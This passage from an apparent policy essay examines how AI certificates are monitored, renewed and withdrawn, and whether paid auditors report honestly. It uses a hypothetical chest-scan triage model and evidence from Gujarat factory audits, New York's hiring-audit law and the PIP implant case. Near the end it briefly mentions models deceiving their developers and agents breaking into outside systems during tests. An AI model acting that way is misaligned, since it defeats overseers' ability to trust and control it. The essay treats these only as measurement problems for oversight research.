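The last assumption is the weakest. If the true rate had always been 0.65%, the certificate would still be correct, but a chart with the alarm level at 4 would sound about every seven and a half months. An alarm should therefore start a review rather than end the certificate. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) takes the same approach to AI systems that grade other clinical AI. When clinicians disagree with the grader more often, the cause may be the grader, the system it grades or a change in the mix of patients.

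Ten hospitals could pool their results to find a fault in a new model version within weeks. Pooling is less useful for detecting a change at one hospital, because results from the other nine would dilute its effect.

Changes in the cases are often easier to detect than changes in the miss rate. If the share of portable scans rises from 5% to 30%, about 21 of a week's 70 urgent scans will be portable, instead of the usual three or four. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. Both are needed because a change in the data may be harmless, and the hospital can only watch for changes in what it records.

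These delays weaken the case for relying on monitoring alone. They also limit what continuous assurance can achieve, because engineers who update the assurance case every hour still get only ten new urgent scans a day. The hospital knows when it buys a scanner or installs a new version, so it seems best to suspend the certificate then and use monitoring to look for other changes.

Many hospitals don't monitor their AI. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites a survey in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of FDA-registered AI health-care tools.

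### Changes agreed in advance

If every update needed a new approval, companies might leave known faults in place. American law therefore lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes when it submits a device for review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The plan may also cover models that update automatically.

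In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA said that a significant change outside a company's plan would probably need a new submission. Selling the changed device without one would generally be illegal, and the agency could seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a plan.

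Fibresolve, which reads chest CT scans to help diagnose a scarring lung disease, has been updated under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. The old version recognised 34 of the 83 patients with the disease, and the new one 37. The plan required the company to show that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by more than ten percentage points, and the new version passed easily.

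A ten-point margin would be useless for the chest scans, because it could allow the miss rate to rise from 0.4% to 10.4%. Repeating the original test would be too strict. If the company required no more than 12 misses among 3,000 fresh urgent scans, a new version exactly as good as the old one would fail 42% of the time. A plan for this model would need a larger test or a small, explicit allowance for a higher miss rate. It should also compare each version with the original. Otherwise, five updates that each add 0.2 points could raise the miss rate from 0.4% to 1.4%.

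Such a plan covers only the company's own changes. It can't foresee that a hospital will open a second intensive care unit.

### Expiry and withdrawal

Schedules for rechecking vary widely. AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter, American banks now set their own timetable for revalidation, and a European certificate for a medical device can last five years.

When a certificate expires, the company has to prove that the limit still holds. Withdrawing a certificate before then normally requires someone else to prove that the model exceeds the limit. After a year, the hospital has results for about 3,650 urgent scans. If the certifier uses only these, it can renew the 0.65% limit only if the model missed at most 15. The hospital would need at least 33 misses to show with 95% confidence that the true rate exceeds 0.65%.

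| True miss rate | Chance of failing to renew | Chance of 33 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 39% | Almost none |
| 0.8% | More than 99% | 26% |

Withdrawal alone would usually leave the worse model in use for another year. Strict renewal would often remove a good model, but the certifier can avoid this by printing whatever limit the year's results support. With 20 misses, that limit would be 0.80%, and the hospital could decide whether to accept it.

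Under the European Union's medical device regulation, a notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements and doesn't correct the problem in time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends a similar range of responses for hospitals, from recalibrating a degraded model to withdrawing it, depending on the risk. Switching off a model that acts as a safeguard can also be dangerous, so *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* recommends checking the fallback before release. This hospital would go back to reading scans in order of arrival, which is safe only if the hospital hasn't cut radiologists' hours in the meantime.

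Software can help enforce the dates. On the platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), a model can't reach clinicians' screens without a label that gives its version, intended use and last revalidation date. A hospital could also block any model whose certificate has expired.

The validity line of the chest-scan certificate could now read:

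- **Period of validity:** twelve months from signature, for this version only. The certifier then calculates a new limit from the hospital's own results.
- **Suspended at once by:** a new model version, alarm threshold or scanner type; an update to a scanner's image processing; portable machines taking more than 10% of urgent scans in any month; or a decision to stop reading unflagged scans. For a new scanner or image-processing update, the hospital may resume use after a silent trial of 150 urgent scans without a miss, but the limit is then 2% until the certifier has enough results for a stricter one. The other changes need a new assessment.
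- **Reviewed within two weeks if:** the running total of misses passes 4, or a missed scan seriously harms a patient.
- **Withdrawn if:** the model misses 33 or more urgent scans in twelve months, or the review finds a fault that the company can't correct. Scans then go back to the order of arrival.

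## Whether paid auditors report honestly and whether certificates reduce harm

The hospital can rely on the chest-scan certificate only if the certifier reports what the tests showed, but in most schemes the company that wants a good result chooses and pays the certifier. Supporters of outside assurance think it will still catch much of what developers miss or choose not to mention. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the annual audits in Illinois as real, if modest, accountability and predicts that the state's law will speed up the growth of auditing expertise.

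Critics expect companies to look for lenient assessors and then use the certificate as cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. The Illinois law bars financial interests between auditor and developer, but the developer still picks the auditor. The auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own published safety plan, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that some developers' commitments are too vague to audit, such as the statement that they "may also solicit external expert input".

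Hardly anyone has tested these predictions on AI, but economists have tested them on factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to send its pollution regulator an annual audit. The factory hires a certified auditor, who has to visit three times and measure pollutants in the factory's air and water. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

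Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 factories, chose about half at random, and made four changes for that half:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool.
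- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of these factories without warning the auditors. The table gives approximate results for all pollutants.

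| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | According to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory hires the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors often reported figures just below the limit. They reported airborne particle levels between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories. In the rechecks, only 19% of factories were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

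The new system removed about 80% of the false reports. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported a reading within the limit 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so the drop did not come from attracting more honest people.

Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly in waste water. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to lose from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than 50%.

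Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them mattered most. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors in a longer one.

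### How far this carries over to AI

The same treatment would suit the chest-scan model, because a second laboratory can repeat the measurement. Suppose a certifier reports a miss rate of 0.4% for a model that really misses 2%. The laboratory tests the model on 300 fresh urgent scans and treats four or more misses as suspicious. This test would flag the false report 85% of the time, and would flag an honest report of 0.4% only 3% of the time. If the true rate were 0.8%, it would flag the false report only 22% of the time.

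Rechecking also reduces what a dishonest certifier can expect to gain. If a laboratory rechecks one certificate in five, the chance of exposing the large lie rises from 5% to about 17%. The loss needed to deter a certifier with $50,000 of further work at stake then falls from $1 million to $300,000.

The laboratory has to select its own test scans. Auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented numbers, but an AI certifier can mislead buyers with accurate numbers if it accepts a favorable test set from the company. Rechecking the model on the same 3,000 scans would give the same misleading result.

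The Gujarat experiment is a weaker guide to auditing frontier AI developers. Two laboratories can measure the same waste water and compare results, but there is no agreed way to measure a model's tendency to deceive its developers. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms available in the first year, whereas few organisations can assess a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when clients are complex, as frontier developers are.

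Somebody also has to act on an honest report. New York City's law on hiring algorithms left that part weak.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, took effect in July 2023. It requires employers to commission audits of their automated hiring tools, publish the audits and notify applicants that they use such a tool. Five months later, 155 student investigators looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, according to *Null Compliance* (2024).

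The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason not to publish it. The law sets no minimum score, but a published audit could help someone sue for discrimination, which may cost the employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. The tools may be fair, or employers with unfair tools may not have published their audits. Suppose 40 employers commission audits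 and half of them score below 0.8. If only two of that half publish, and all of the other 20 do, then 91% of the 22 published audits will be reassuring.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that some of these concerned the independence of the companies' auditors. One test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking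 the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process to look for violations before receiving complaints. It has since gained money, staff and a research division, and algorithmic decisions are among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes may lead to more cases under the hiring law, but it is too early to tell.

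### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. In the early 2000s, it began filling some implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of medical gel. European law required a notified body to approve the company's quality system, so PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

TÜV assessed PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and approved the company each time. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that TÜV announced every visit and never examined an implant or the company's business records. PIP had also falsified its invoices and kept the industrial silicone out of its books, so a quick look at the records might not have exposed the fraud. The French authorities uncovered it in 2010, and PIP went bankrupt the same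 year.

With PIP insolvent, many of the women sued the certifier. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Two German courts rejected her claim, and the country's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a certifier. The Court of Justice ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that notified bodies such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left each country to decide when a certifier must pay damages.

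French courts took ten years to settle the question:

- In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable.
- In 2015, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts.
- In February 2021, the Aix court ruled against TÜV in another case. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) called this the first appeal ruling to hold TÜV liable.
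- The Paris court then also held TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.
- In 2023, the highest court confirmed TÜV's liability for good, which Le Quotidien du Médecin called a step towards compensation for tens of thousands of women.

Prescrire, a French medical journal, explains that several warning signs should have prompted TÜV to make stricter checks and carry out an unannounced audit. The judges did not hold that TÜV should have inspected everything from the start. The court also noted that TÜV's French subsidiary had mixed its audit work with managing PIP's payments for certification. The date when TÜV's fault began was disputed. The Cour de cassation (2023) partly overturned an appeal ruling that had dated the consequences of TÜV's failings from April 2001. The appeal judges had also found that the fraud began in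 late 2002 and that an audit in November 2004 should have revealed it.

An auditor who reads the chest-scan company's release reports but never runs the model is in much the same position as TÜV was. European rules on medical devices now require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on sample products. For software, certifiers could do part of that check much more often, because comparing the digital fingerprint of the model running at a hospital with that of the tested version takes only minutes. This comparison would not expose a forged test report.

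### What each remedy changes for the auditor

| Remedy | Effect on the auditor's incentives | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | A lenient report no longer wins the next contract | The client can still offer a bribe or other work |
| Fixed fees from a pool | The client can't withhold payment or push the price below the cost of testing | An auditor can keep the money and skip the tests |
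| Rotation | The auditor has less future income from this client to protect, and a successor may find the errors | Lenient auditors still attract other clients, and each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Liability | A careless signature can lead to damages | Courts are slow, and the certifier's money may run out |
| Public inspection of auditors | A false report can end the auditor's right to practise | Inspectors must be able to repeat the work |
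| Insurance against model failures | An insurer that employs the auditor loses money if the report is too favourable | Insurers care only about the losses they cover |

Assigning auditors and paying them from pooled fees has the best supporting evidence, but only when combined with rechecks. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and report whatever the factory wanted. Duflo and colleagues argue that rechecks alone would also be weak, because auditors known for leniency would still attract clients.

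Rotating auditors looks less promising. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years in a row, and false reports were still common. After a series of American accounting scandals, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended mandatory rotation of financial auditors. Congress left it out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and instead created a non-profit board that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Similar inspectors could recheck AI audits, as the Comptroller's staff did in New York when they reviewed the same 32 companies and found 17 possible problems where the first review had found one.

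Liability can punish a certifier, but the French rulings came too late to protect PIP's patients. Its effect also depends on how much the certifier can pay. The chest-scan certificate limits the certifier's liability to $5 million, enough for about 125 claims the size of Schmitt's. Liability therefore seems more useful alongside rechecks than in place of them.

### Insurers who pay when a model fails

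Performance insurance pays the buyer if a model does worse than promised. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay a hospital $50,000 for every missed urgent scan beyond 24 in a year. The insurer can expect to pay less than $1,000 a year if the model misses 0.4% of urgent scans, but about $280,000 if it misses 0.8%. It therefore has a strong reason to hire a strict tester before setting the price and to monitor the results afterwards.

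The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools fall well below their initial accuracy. The company behind AIUC-1 sells insurance alongside its standard. None of them seems to have published claims records that would let outsiders see whether insured models fail less often.

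An insurer's interests also differ from a patient's, because it can cut its losses not only by improving the model but also by excluding portable scans from the policy or disputing claims. The $50,000 goes to the hospital, and a patient whose clot went unnoticed may receive none of it. One faulty update could cause claims at hundreds of hospitals at once, so insurers will probably cap what they pay. They also have no record of past losses from which to price insurance for the catastrophes that the Illinois law covers.

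A group of hospitals that use the chest-scan model could combine several of these remedies, and the certificate could then include:

- **Appointment and payment:** the hospitals drew the certifier by lot from five qualified firms. The company paid a fixed fee into the hospitals' fund before the draw.
- **Recheck:** another laboratory retests one in five of the group's certificates, chosen at random, on 300 fresh urgent scans. Four or more misses lead to a full review.
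- **Insurance:** the insurer pays the hospital $50,000 for each missed urgent scan beyond 24 in a year, and may inspect the test records.

### Evidence that certification reduces harm

There seems to be no study showing that certifying AI has reduced harm. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether New York's law has made hiring discrimination better or worse, partly because they don't know which employers use the tools.

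The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence from another field, but it compared two kinds of audit among factories that were all required to be audited. It therefore shows that more honest audits can reduce pollution, but not whether ordinary audits do. The regulator considered ordinary audits so unreliable that its staff mostly reviewed them as a formality.

A trial with chest-scan models would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals that are about to buy a model either to buy only a certified one or to choose as they normally would. If certification reduced the miss rate from 0.8% to 0.6%, the trial would need about 27,000 urgent scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fifteen hospitals of this size could supply both groups within a year, although differences between hospitals would raise the number needed, perhaps several times over. The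 researchers should also measure how long urgent patients wait, because radiologists who trust a certificate may take longer to open the unflagged scans.

Nobody could run such a trial on catastrophic failures of frontier models, because they are too rare. Researchers could at most compare near misses, such as agents breaking into outside systems during tests, between developers with strict outside audits and developers without them. They would have to account for strict auditors finding more incidents to report.
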